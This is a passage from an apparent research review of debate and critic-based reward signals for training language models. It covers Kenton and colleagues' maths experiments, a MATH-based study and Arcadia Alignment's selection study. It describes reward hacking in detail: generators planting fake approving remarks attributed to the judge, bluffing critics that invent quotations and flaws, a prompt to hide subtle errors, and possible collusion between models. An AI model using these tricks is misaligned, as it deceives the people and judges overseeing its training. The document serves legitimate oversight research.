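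Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped a judge only when it could classify answers better than the judge could alone. That can't easily happen here, since the Analysts and the Evaluator are the same model reading the same texts. Any benefit must come from dividing up the work or from using more computation. An easy way to find out which would be to call the single judge five times and accept an idea only if all five verdicts are positive. This uses as much computation as the panel, and it would also raise precision and lower recall. Salimi and colleagues mention that majority voting was open to reward hacking in their internal experiments, but they give no figures. They also don't compare one round of discussion with two, although Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed their judges' verdicts.

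### A different Dr. GRPO

Salimi and colleagues say that they train the generator with Dr. GRPO, but the formula in their paper isn't the one that Liu and colleagues proposed. In the original, every token of output i receives the advantage Rᵢ − μ, the reward minus the group's mean. Bay and Yearick and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describe it the same way. The formula in "Debate as Reward" is

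Aᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ × (1/Lᵢ) / mean(1/L)

where Aᵢ,ₜ is the advantage of token t, Lᵢ is the length of output i in tokens, and the mean covers the whole group. This brings back a division by length, which Dr. GRPO exists to remove. The paper also calls Aᵢ "standardized", which normally means divided by the standard deviation, although one of its captions says that the training leaves this division out.

Suppose the panel accepts two of eight ideas, so each rejected idea has an advantage of −0.25. Half the ideas are 100 tokens long and half are 400. Under the original Dr. GRPO, every token of a rejected idea gets −0.25. Under the formula in the paper, a token gets −0.40 in a short rejected idea and −0.10 in a long one. The generator can therefore reduce the penalty on each token of a rejected idea by making the idea longer.

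Salimi and colleagues want to prevent this kind of padding, and argue that without the division, long outputs would have too much influence on the update. Liu and colleagues, however, traced padding to the division. In their experiments on maths problems, standard GRPO kept producing longer responses even as the reward levelled off, and removing both divisions made wrong answers much shorter.

The mistake may be only in the write-up. The paper's table of settings lists the loss type as "dr. grpo", so the code may have used the original method. If the code used the printed formula, the effect could be large, since a panel with a recall of 0.30 rejects most ideas.

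The settings also omit any penalty for moving away from the starting model, although the reward comes from language models rather than a rule-based check.

### How good are the trained model's ideas?

Salimi and colleagues compare their trained model with the untrained base model, a version fine-tuned to imitate 80 examples from the conference papers, and four other systems. GPT Researcher searches the web and writes reports, ResearchAgent criticises and revises its own ideas, AI Scientist-v2 automates whole research projects, and LDC is an earlier idea generator trained with reinforcement learning. All of them run on the same Qwen model.

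For the human evaluation, computer science PhD candidates contributed 30 open research questions, and AI experts rated anonymised ideas from 1 to 5.

| System | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, best of 10 ideas | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |
| Base model | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| Fine-tuned on 80 examples | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| GPT Researcher | 2.47 | 3.17 | 2.69 |
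| ResearchAgent | 2.46 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 2.12 | 3.02 | 2.70 |
| LDC | 2.62 | 2.86 | 2.67 |

The trained model leads on novelty and effectiveness, but both the base model and GPT Researcher score higher on feasibility, although the paper's abstract claims a significant advantage on all three measures. The table gives only averages, but if ratings of individual ideas have a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between two averages over 30 ideas has a standard error of about 0.26. The gain of 0.60 in novelty would then be hard to explain by chance, the gain of 0.45 in effectiveness less so, and the loss of 0.16 in feasibility could easily be noise.

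The untrained base model scores higher than each of the four other systems on every measure, so beating those systems is little evidence that the training helped. The relevant comparison is with the base model, but that comparison isn't fair.

The trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and then picked the one it rated most novel. Salimi and colleagues added this step to match the computation used by systems such as ResearchAgent, which call the model many times. But the base model wrote only one idea per question, and the fine-tuned model didn't get ten attempts either. Some of the gain in novelty may come from choosing among ten ideas, which an untrained model could do too. The researchers also instructed the trained model to ignore feasibility when choosing, which may account for part of the loss in feasibility.

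The fine-tuned model's results are another reason for caution. With one attempt per question and a quarter as many examples, it closed almost half of the novelty gap between the base model and the trained model. However, the feasibility of its ideas fell much further, and their effectiveness hardly changed.

A language model, Qwen2.5 72B, also scored ideas for questions from the conference papers and from the output of the original AI Scientist. The scores only partly support the claim by Salimi and colleagues that their method "consistently outperforms all baselines". It came first for novelty on all three sets of questions, but when the judge rated each idea separately, it came first for effectiveness on only one set and never for feasibility. On the ICLR questions, ResearchAgent scored 4.67 for effectiveness, the base model 4.42 and the trained model 4.40.

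The trained model looks better when the judge compares ideas in pairs, ranking first for novelty and effectiveness on every set but last or nearly last for feasibility. However, Salimi and colleagues rescale the pairwise scores so that the best system gets 5 and the worst gets 1, so even a slight lead could produce scores as far apart as 5.00 and 1.05.

In one published example, the question was how to detect and reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, without access to the correct facts. The base model suggested paying people to rate the answers. The trained model suggested asking the language model follow-up questions about its answer, looking for contradictions, and revising the answer until they disappear. The trained model's idea is more specific and fits the question better, but it is less clear that it is new, since GPT Researcher and AI Scientist-v2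 also proposed checking a model's answers for consistency.

### What does the deliberation contribute?

None of these results isolates the effect of the panel on the generator. The benchmark compares judges on a fixed set of ideas, while the evaluations compare a model trained with the panel to models trained in other ways or not at all. Salimi and colleagues trained against earlier judges and found several forms of reward hacking by reading the outputs, but they don't report how good the resulting ideas were. Their evidence shows that the final panel is stricter than a single judge, but they didn't measure whether it also leads to better research ideas.

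A direct test would be to train two copies of the generator on the same questions, one rewarded by the panel and the other by the single judge. Experts would then rate one idea per question from each copy without knowing which copy wrote it. The panel-trained copy wouldn't necessarily get higher ratings, because the panel gives fewer false rewards but also withholds many rewards that the generator could have learned from.

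Work on other tasks includes comparisons closer to this one. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* reports that several rounds of debate provide a richer signal for training reasoning than a single round of majority voting. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* trains agents to make a series of decisions, with a reward that comes partly from a debate about whether each decision is justified. A judge strongly preferred these agents' decisions to those of agents trained without the debate reward, and their performance on the original task was almost as good. The task had its own reward, so a gain in the judge's approval could be checked against performance.

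## Does a trained critic keep the generator from fooling the judge?

Kenton and colleagues (August 2026) trained a generator on a judge's verdicts, with and without a critic, and measured how often the judge was wrong as training went on. The critic largely stopped the generator from fooling the judge, but only when the critic's objections had to be short.

### The rules of the game

1. The generator gets a maths problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
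2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes an objection.
3. The judge reads all of this and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does so eight times, independently.
4. The generator's reward is r, the share of votes that went its way. The critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Eight votes reduce the effect of luck but don't remove it, so a judge that is equally likely to vote either way typically gives the generator a reward about 0.18 above or below 0.5. More votes would narrow that gap but wouldn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

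The critic's objection has a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic loses reward in proportion to any excess. A player that doesn't mark off its private reasoning in the required format gets −1 instead of its share of the votes.

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both generator and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its parameters never change. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, which were kept out of training. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues chose a weaker judge because they expect developers to use existing models to supervise the training of more capable ones.

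The generator and critic share parameters, so every update affects both. About half of each batch trains the generator, and the rest trains the critic. To train the critic, the trainer samples several objections to the same solution. To train the generator, it samples several solutions and one objection to each.

Neither the judge nor the opponent sees a player's private reasoning. This reasoning doesn't count toward the word limit, so the critic can work through the whole problem before writing its 100 words.

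The tasks are mathematical so that an answer key can show when the judge is wrong. In the main experiment, only one comparison run used the key in training, where it supplied the reward. The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and were hard enough that the model could still improve at both solving and criticising.

### Accuracy with and without the critic

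| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic added 2.1 points, or 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Even without a critic, the generator became better than its judge at solving the problems.

The critic made a larger difference after the peak. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but with the critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. This matters more than the two extra points because, on an open-ended task, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training then.

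Kenton and colleagues track the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Let TP be the number of correct answers that the judge accepts and FN the number that it rejects. Let FP be the number of wrong answers that it accepts and TN the number that it rejects. Then

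MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge of 100 research ideas in the first section has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.65. The MCC drops to 0.30 once the generator's wording trick raises the false acceptances from 2 to 20. When most of the generator's answers are right, the MCC is more informative than the share of correct verdicts. If the generator solves 75% of the problems, a judge that accepts everything is right 75% of the time, but its MCC counts as 0.

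The MCC fell steadily during training with the judge alone, but held up for much longer with the critic. A falling MCC doesn't prove that the generator is fooling the judge, since a better generator's mistakes may be harder to spot. But without the critic, the generator was getting worse at mathematics while the judge rewarded it more.

The two-point difference in peak accuracy is less certain than it looks. Kenton and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.9987 that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, although answers to a hard problem tend to all be wrong. If this correlation reduced the effective number of answers to a quarter of the total, the probability would be about 0.93. The calculation also pools the answers from all runs of each kind, so it doesn't account for chance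 differences between runs, of which there were only seven.

Differences in training speed also weaken the comparison. Debate used a quarter of the judge-only run's learning rate, to keep the training of two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained solutions. Slower training delays hacking as well as learning. Kenton and colleagues don't report a judge-only run at the lower rate, so it's unclear how much of the stability comes from the critic. Slow training is unlikely to explain all of it, because the generator learned more mathematics with the critic than it ever did without one, and then kept its accuracy for more than half of the run.

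They also checked whether the players had stopped changing, since a steady win rate could mean either that both had stopped learning or that both were improving equally fast. They played versions of the generator against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The generator improved until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. They found no clear sign of cycling, in which each player learns to beat the other's latest tactic and forgets how to beat older ones.

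### How the generator fooled the judge

Without a critic, the generator learned to write with great authority, to take mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes to declare that a problem was flawed. It also learned to add remarks approving its own solution, written as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60% of the way. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

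In one published example, from a run with no critic, the generator was given a problem about a secretary who types letters from a pile, always taking the top one. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The task is to count the possible orders of typing after lunch. The generator answered 128, which is correct only if letter 9 is still to come and the secretary types it first. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type some older letters before it arrives. Counting these cases as well gives 704. The generator's solution included notes saying that the critic could find no flaw and that the judge would find the logic easy to follow. The judge retraced the generator's steps and accepted the answer.

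The prompts mention a critic even when none takes part, which may have suggested the trick to the generator. Telling the judge to ignore such remarks might have blocked the trick, but probably not the shortcuts or the confident tone. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also finds that language models without special training as judges are easy to exploit when they judge mathematics.

These habits spread easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained with the answer key did much better on those problems than on new ones. The model trained on the judge's verdicts was almost as good at winning votes on new problems as on the ones it had trained on. Their explanation is that a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question, while mathematical skills are more specific. On open-ended tasks, a few prompts where the judge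 is easy to fool may therefore be enough to teach the generator a trick that it uses everywhere.

With a critic present, the generator no longer showed these habits late in training, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why. One plausible reason is that approving remarks sway the judge much less when a specific objection immediately follows them.

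### What did the critic learn?

The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, and this often convinced the judge. In one game, the generator had to find the smallest possible sum of three positive numbers whose product is 1, under a further condition. It showed that the sum couldn't be below about 3.62 and assumed that the numbers could reach this limit. The critic objected that they couldn't, and the judge confirmed this because the three numbers would have to be equal at the limit, so each would be 1 and their sum would be 3, not 3.62.

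The critic also learned to quibble. It would object, for example, that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. Such objections occasionally won a few votes but rarely a majority. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it hardly ever did.

The reward explains the change. When a solution is correct, a critic that concedes probably loses all eight votes and gets nothing, while a critic whose quibble wins over a single vote gets 0.125, so training favours quibbling. After training, critics given the default prompt, which told them to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, behaved the same way as critics told to make the strongest possible case against every solution.

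In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who has to argue the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. They discard the critic after training, so they don't mind if it lies as long as the generator's solutions improve. This makes some sense, because a misleading objection that takes about the same number of votes from every solution to a problem doesn't change their ranking. Such objections do harm when they take more votes from correct solutions than from wrong ones.

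Judges could often tell when the critic was bluffing. In one game, the generator correctly solved a logarithm problem, and the critic claimed that it had treated a special case inconsistently. The judge worked through the case, found no error, and sided with the generator. Kenton and colleagues still found the transcripts disappointing. Alongside real objections, the critic used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject a solution because of some catastrophic flaw.

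### Why does the critic need a word limit?

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer texts. The generator's accuracy then collapsed.

The collapse likely happened because the generator had no useful reward signal left. If the critic wins every vote, correct and wrong solutions both receive 0. Any remaining differences in reward depend on which solutions the critic's rhetoric happens to work against.

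Kenton and colleagues think the critic has an advantage because it moves second. It can tailor its objection to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any objection. This makes the game strict towards the generator, which they partly welcome. But they also think that, by default, debate training leads to a critic that fools the judge unless something restrains the players. They contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier problems, where accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

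Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words led to similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. Training breaks down somewhere between 150 words and no limit, but the exact point is unknown and probably depends on the judge.

A critic that can't explain a subtle error within the word limit may lose to a wrong solution, and the generator then learns to repeat the error. The objection about the three numbers took fewer than 100 words because the judge could do the remaining algebra itself. An objection to a research proposal may need much more space. To show that an earlier paper already contains the idea, a critic has to describe the paper's method, match it to the proposal and explain why the remaining differences are minor, and in 100 words it may be able to do little more than name the paper.

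A length limit also doesn't restrict other forms of persuasion. The critics that used capital letters or invented catastrophes all stayed within their limit.

### Other changes that didn't help

Kenton and colleagues also report several variations that failed. The first two in the table have no critic.

| Variation | Result, compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| The judge sees two solutions and picks the better one | The generator fooled the judge sooner |
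| The generator writes short numbered steps | Lower peak accuracy, then a faster decline |
| Debate with a critic whose parameters stay fixed | Similar or worse |
| Debate in which the judge can declare a draw | Similar or worse |

The failure of pairwise comparison is surprising, because a correct solution should help the judge see what is wrong with an incorrect one. Kenton and colleagues found that the judge chose between solutions for reasons other than correctness. It has to do this when both solutions are right or both are wrong. If each solution has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the other, that happens in 58% of pairs. The true share is probably higher, since solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The winner of these pairs still receives the full reward of 1, so the generator learns to produce whatever else the judge prefers.

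Pairwise judging has led to a similar problem on tasks without an answer key. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model trained with a pairwise judge learned to rewrite the user's request to add requirements that only its own answer met, which made the rival answer look worse.

Kenton and colleagues conclude from the runs with fixed critics that the critic has to learn along with the generator. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together are a more elaborate fixed grader, and the generator can learn to exploit weaknesses in the pair as it would in the judge alone. The Analysts and the Evaluator in the panel that Salimi and colleagues used to reward research ideas are fixed too. Their discussion may make the panel harder to fool at the start, but the panel can't adapt to a new trick. The evidence that critics need to learn is still thin, because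 the runs with fixed critics were preliminary and covered only mathematics.

### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

In a longer version of the game, the generator replies to the objection before the judge votes, and the reply earns the same reward as the solution. Adding this reply made no difference with the ordinary judge. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself.

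The weakened judge did worst alone, better with a critic, and best when the generator could also reply. With the reply, the generator's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the ordinary judge and a single objection. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the ordinary judge's but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. This would be encouraging for training on research ideas, where judges are poor from the start.

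The transcripts are less encouraging. Against the weakened judge, the critic relied on bluffs, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The judge often believed it. In one game, the critic asked the judge to look closely at a derivative without saying what was wrong with it. The generator replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and the judge correctly accepted the answer. But the generator's replies also became more heated, with capital letters and accusations against the critic.

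In the tests by Elasky and colleagues, rebuttals barely affected the verdicts. Their debaters weren't trained to win debates, so they had less reason to bluff. A rebuttal is presumably most useful when the objection is false and the judge can't tell on its own.

### Players with instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also tested a prompt that worked against the aim of training. They told the generator to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and make the wrong answer convincing. Early in training the generator followed these instructions, sometimes clumsily, as when one solution included the sentence "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

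Later the generator ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, probably because solving a problem is an easier way to win votes than defending a wrong answer. It reached about the same peak accuracy as under the normal prompt, with or without a critic, so the recovery isn't due to debate. Once accuracy had recovered, though, debate again protected the judge better than training without a critic did.

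With the weakened judge and no critic, the misleading prompt even slowed the hacking. The generator spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore its instructions, and by then its rewards were already high.

A critic instructed to mislead didn't improve in the same way. When paired with the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors because they won votes. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the generator's accuracy rose about as much as it did with a normal critic. The generator can apparently learn from a fairly dishonest critic, as long as correct solutions still win more votes than wrong ones.

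Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. The instruction to deceive came only from a prompt, and the generator learned to disregard it. A tendency to deceive from earlier training might be much harder to remove. The method also relies on the two players competing. Kenton and colleagues note that models that are already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, and they expect debate to work only if training starts from models that don't cooperate this way.

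### Can a critic learn to convince the judge of the truth?

The critic in the main experiment earns its reward by making the generator lose, whether or not the solution is correct. An alternative is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the right verdict. This requires an answer key, so it won't work for open-ended tasks, but it shows what a critic could achieve in the best case.

Kenton and colleagues kept the generator fixed and trained the critic in two ways. In the first, they rewarded the critic for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the second, they rewarded it when the judge reached the correct verdict after reading what it wrote, and it improved only slowly.

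The critic could therefore learn to recognise a wrong answer but had trouble persuading the judge. The judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or the judge may too rarely change its verdict. The second explanation would fit the title finding of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) and the programming debate in which Elasky and colleagues saw a judge reject a correct objection with high confidence.

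This is a problem for the 2018 argument, which assumes that a weak judge will recognise a flaw once someone points it out. If judges often don't, a better critic won't help much, and a critic trained to win votes may do better by learning what persuades the judge than by examining the solution. Judges' failure to recognise flaws may also help explain why debate fell short of the accuracy that the answer key made possible, although Kenton and colleagues say they don't know the reason.

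### Would the critic help on tasks without a right answer?

Kenton and colleagues consider this the most important open question. They warn that without an objective truth to check against, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are merely persuasive or flattering.

When the critic bluffed about the logarithm problem in the games described above, the judge could redo the calculation and see that nothing was wrong. If a critic says that a proposal's test set is too small, the judge has nothing to calculate and can only decide how much the point matters. Quibbles rarely won a majority in mathematics, but they could win many more votes on research proposals. The word limit might then fail to restrain the critic and still leave too little room for a serious objection.

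In one respect, mathematics may be a harder case than research proposals. The judge in these experiments has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. So even when the critic finds a real error in the reasoning, the judge may still have to solve the whole problem. Someone judging a research proposal can mark it down for the flawed reasoning.

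Kenton and colleagues suggest testing debate on open-ended tasks by training smaller models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* shows that this can reveal when a generator is fooling its training judge. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, served as the judge without special training, its rewards rose quickly, but scores from the much larger gpt-oss-120B improved only slightly. A stronger judge can be fooled too. The trick of adding requirements to the user's request also worked on GPT-4.1, which treated them as the user's own. If the same tricks work on both judges, both sets of scores will rise and the outputs will wrongly appear to have improved. Any such test would therefore need human experts to rate at least a sample of the outputs.

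## Why do some training runs teach the critic to fool the judge?

Kenton and colleagues contrast their experiment with a concurrent one from 2026. There, the critic learned to make the judge reject correct solutions, but the generator's solutions still improved.

### Better solutions, worse verdicts

The experiment used the harder questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, served as both generator and critic. The judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B in some runs and the untrained Qwen model in others.

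The team tried two forms of debate. In the two-turn form, the generator proposes a solution, the critic attacks it and the judge decides. In the four-turn form, the generator also replies to the attack, and the critic then makes a final statement. For comparison, the team trained one generator on the answer key and another on the judge's verdicts without a critic.

With the weak judge, all four generators became more accurate on new problems. The two trained through debate scored between the one trained on verdicts alone and the one trained on the answer key. With the stronger judge, the four hardly differed, because that judge could classify almost every solution correctly from the start and a critic could improve its accuracy only a little.

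In the four-turn debates, the weak judge's share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

Debate's lead over the judge alone is weak evidence that debate works better, because each curve comes from a single run and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the run without a critic. The change in the critic is easier to believe because it appeared with both judges and is clear in the transcripts.

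### How the critic won

The critic's main strategy was to declare repeatedly, in harsh and emotional language, that the solution was incomplete or inadequate, whether or not it had found a fault. In the four-turn debates, it also learned to say in its opening critique that the solution appeared correct, then call it incorrect in its final statement.

Both strategies follow from the rules. The critic's reward depends only on rejection, so it never gains by conceding. The critic also speaks last, so nobody can respond to its final statement. The generator can refute an objection raised earlier, but if the critic agrees at first, the generator has nothing to refute and wastes its reply. Agreeing early doesn't lower the critic's reward, because only the final verdict counts.

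But the critic in the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues also earned its reward from rejection and spoke last, so these two features can't explain why the experiments differed. Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH questions, which left few real errors to find.

As the generator improves, the critic has more reason to bluff by claiming errors in correct solutions, even if the judge gets no easier to fool. Suppose a bluff succeeds against one correct solution in ten. If the generator is right 60% of the time, a critic that exposes every real error wins 40% of its games that way, and bluffing against the correct solutions wins it another 6%. If the generator is right 95% of the time, the critic wins only 5% of its games by exposing real errors and another 9.5% by bluffing.

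The length limits may have made things worse. The team capped each piece of text, including private reasoning, at 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues think this was a way of weakening a model that would otherwise have had little left to learn. The cap also gave the critic little space to work through a problem before attacking, but over three times as much room for rhetoric as Kenton's critics, who had at most 150 words. No run varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear which mattered most.

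### How can a generator learn when the judge rejects nearly everything?

The trainer in the MATH experiment sampled eight debates per question and subtracted the group's average reward from each generator's reward. If the critic lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, the average falls by that amount too, so the update doesn't change.

In practice a harsh critic also shrinks the differences. Suppose four of the eight solutions are correct, and the judge gives each solution a single verdict of 1 or 0. The table shows what happens under five hypothetical critics.

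| Critic | Judge accepts correct / wrong solutions | Verdicts that are right | Average advantage of a correct solution | Chance that the judge rejects all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90% / 30% | 80% | +0.30 | almost 0% |
| Harsh | 20% / 5% | 58% | +0.075 | 33% |
| Overwhelming | 2% / 0.5% | 51% | +0.0075 | 90% |
| Equally effective against all solutions | 10% / 10% | 50% | 0 | 43% |
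| More effective against correct solutions | 5% / 20% | 43% | −0.075 | 33% |

With the harsh critic, the judge rejects four out of five correct solutions. But a correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the generator keeps learning, at about a quarter of the original strength. Something like this probably happened in the MATH experiment.

The overwhelming critic nearly stops the training, because in nine groups out of ten every solution gets 0 and so has an advantage of zero. In the other groups, when only one solution is accepted, GRPO's division by the standard deviation raises that solution's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65, even if it was accepted by mistake.

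In the last two rows, the generator still receives plenty of rewards, but on average they either teach it nothing or teach it to write wrong solutions. Judge accuracy is almost the same in the third and fourth rows, yet the generator can learn a little from one and nothing from the other. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether training works. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a source of training rewards, similarly argues that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

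On an open-ended task, a developer could recognise an overwhelming critic from the rejection rate alone. The last two would be much harder to recognise, because without an answer key they look the same as a strict judge.

### Is it the critic or its training that helps?

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment imitated debate training without changing any model's parameters. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 objections to each solution and 20 replies to each objection. This produced over 52,000 texts per question and cost about $500. A weaker model judged the texts, and the score was its probability of answering "yes".

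Selection then took the place of training. In best-of-n selection, a program draws n solutions at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. A solution that ranks r-th from the bottom has a probability of

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

of being the one it keeps. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance, compared with 2% in a random draw. A larger n stands for more training. The same procedure, with the ranking reversed, imitates a trained critic by favouring the objections that do the generator most harm.

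The 28 questions covered programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised the accuracy on both the programming questions and the proofs. Using the most damaging of the critic's 50 objections instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference.

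This seems to conflict with the preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic with fixed parameters did no better than the judge alone. One likely reason is that selection treats each question separately, so the generator can't learn a trick on one question and reuse it on the others, a limit Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. Another is that a fixed critic may be good enough until the generator finds such a trick.

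The other reason is that Arcadia averaged each solution's score over 50 objections from its ordinary critic, whereas Kenton's training used only one objection per solution. In a follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's results, averaging over more objections helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging ones helped very little except on programming questions with a reply. Training with several objections from a fixed critic might therefore work better than training with Kenton's single one, though it would take more compute and neither experiment tested it.

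The result also doesn't rule out a modest benefit from training the critic. Selecting the most damaging objections makes the scores noisier because they depend on fewer texts, and that noise could hide a small gain. The debaters also had no private reasoning, to save money, so critics often raised several false objections before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

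One published example shows that the most damaging objection isn't necessarily the most accurate. The task was to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network from its centre. The proposed program used a wrong formula. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6 steps, but the true answer is 5, made up of one step out, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other neighbour. In one objection, the critic also calculated 6 and so counted this case in the formula's favour. The other arguments in that objection left the generator with a 59% chance of winning. In a second objection, the critic wrongly calculated 4 and said that the formula had failed, which reduced the generator's chance to zero.

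The second objection, which Arcadia Alignment describes as a successful counterexample, reaches the right conclusion, but its arithmetic is wrong too. The judge rewarded a confident miscalculation that would have been just as persuasive against a program that gave the correct answer of 5.

### Earlier experiments with assigned sides

Two earlier projects trained debaters on questions about long stories that the judge couldn't read. Each question had two possible answers, and each debater had to defend the one it was given. Quotations were the judge's only direct evidence, and a program checked them against the story.

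In 2023, a team at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a version of Claude 2 to debate. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, and its reward was the margin by which the judge preferred its answer. The team also trained the judge on the correct answers to the training questions. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. But for a given judge, stronger debaters didn't clearly lead to more accurate verdicts. The improvement seems to have come mainly from training the judge, which requires an answer key.

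In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training debaters raised a judge model's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single adviser to persuade the same judge didn't raise it at all. They fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts, then kept it fixed as the judge. The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, trained with a version of direct preference optimisation that takes account of how confident the judge was.

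The two projects' results may differ only because the effect is small. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 75%, chance typically moves the result by about two percentage points. Arnesen and colleagues also gave their debaters a second turn and a better-calibrated judge.

After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much from the stories as before, while the advisers quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' win rates with an untrained GPT-4o as judge correlated at 0.98 with their win rates under the training judge, compared with 0.51 for the advisers. This suggests that the debaters learned to argue in ways that work on judges generally, while the advisers learned the weaknesses of one judge.

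The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading speeches from two advisers who never saw each other's arguments, and 68% with one adviser. Most of the benefit came from seeing the evidence for both answers, and refutation contributed little.

Unlike the MATH critic, these debaters didn't turn to harsh attacks, most likely because their game was symmetrical. Each debater defended the correct answer half the time, and the judge had to choose one of the two answers. A trick that works for any answer helps both sides equally, and it can't lead the judge to reject everything. In the MATH experiment, only one player attacked, so any trick that made attacks more convincing lowered the acceptance rate. The checked quotations also gave the honest side evidence that the other side couldn't make up.

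This symmetry requires two rival answers. The MATH team tried having both debaters propose a solution, but without assigned sides they often proposed essentially the same one and then argued about trivial differences. Two research proposals for the same question would usually differ more, but neither would be based on a story that a program could check quotations against.

### When neither player learns

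In prover-estimator debate, the opponent assigns probabilities to subclaims instead of attacking them. This format should in theory leave little room for bluffing. Guan and Hou trained it on the same kind of reading questions, mostly with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning and trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdict on each subclaim.

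The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover behaved much like the starting model. Results were similar for models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In a published transcript, the estimator gave every subclaim a probability close to 50%, and the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to settle.

Guan and Hou write that the players converged on strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but their measurements show that the prover barely changed, so it can't have learned such strategies. They also argue that the failure is structural and not explained by scale alone. But the theory assumes an estimator that responds almost optimally and a prover that can break a claim into relevant parts, and these small models could do neither. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds, so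 testing the protocol with capable models would take a lot of compute. Until then, this experiment is better evidence of how hard the protocol is to start than of what players would learn once it was running.

### Would different rules help?

The MATH team proposes two repairs but reports no tests of them. One is to penalize the critic heavily when the generator can show that an objection is spurious. The generator can't decide which objections are spurious, because it would reject them all. If the judge decides, the repair relies on the same model that the spurious objections fooled.

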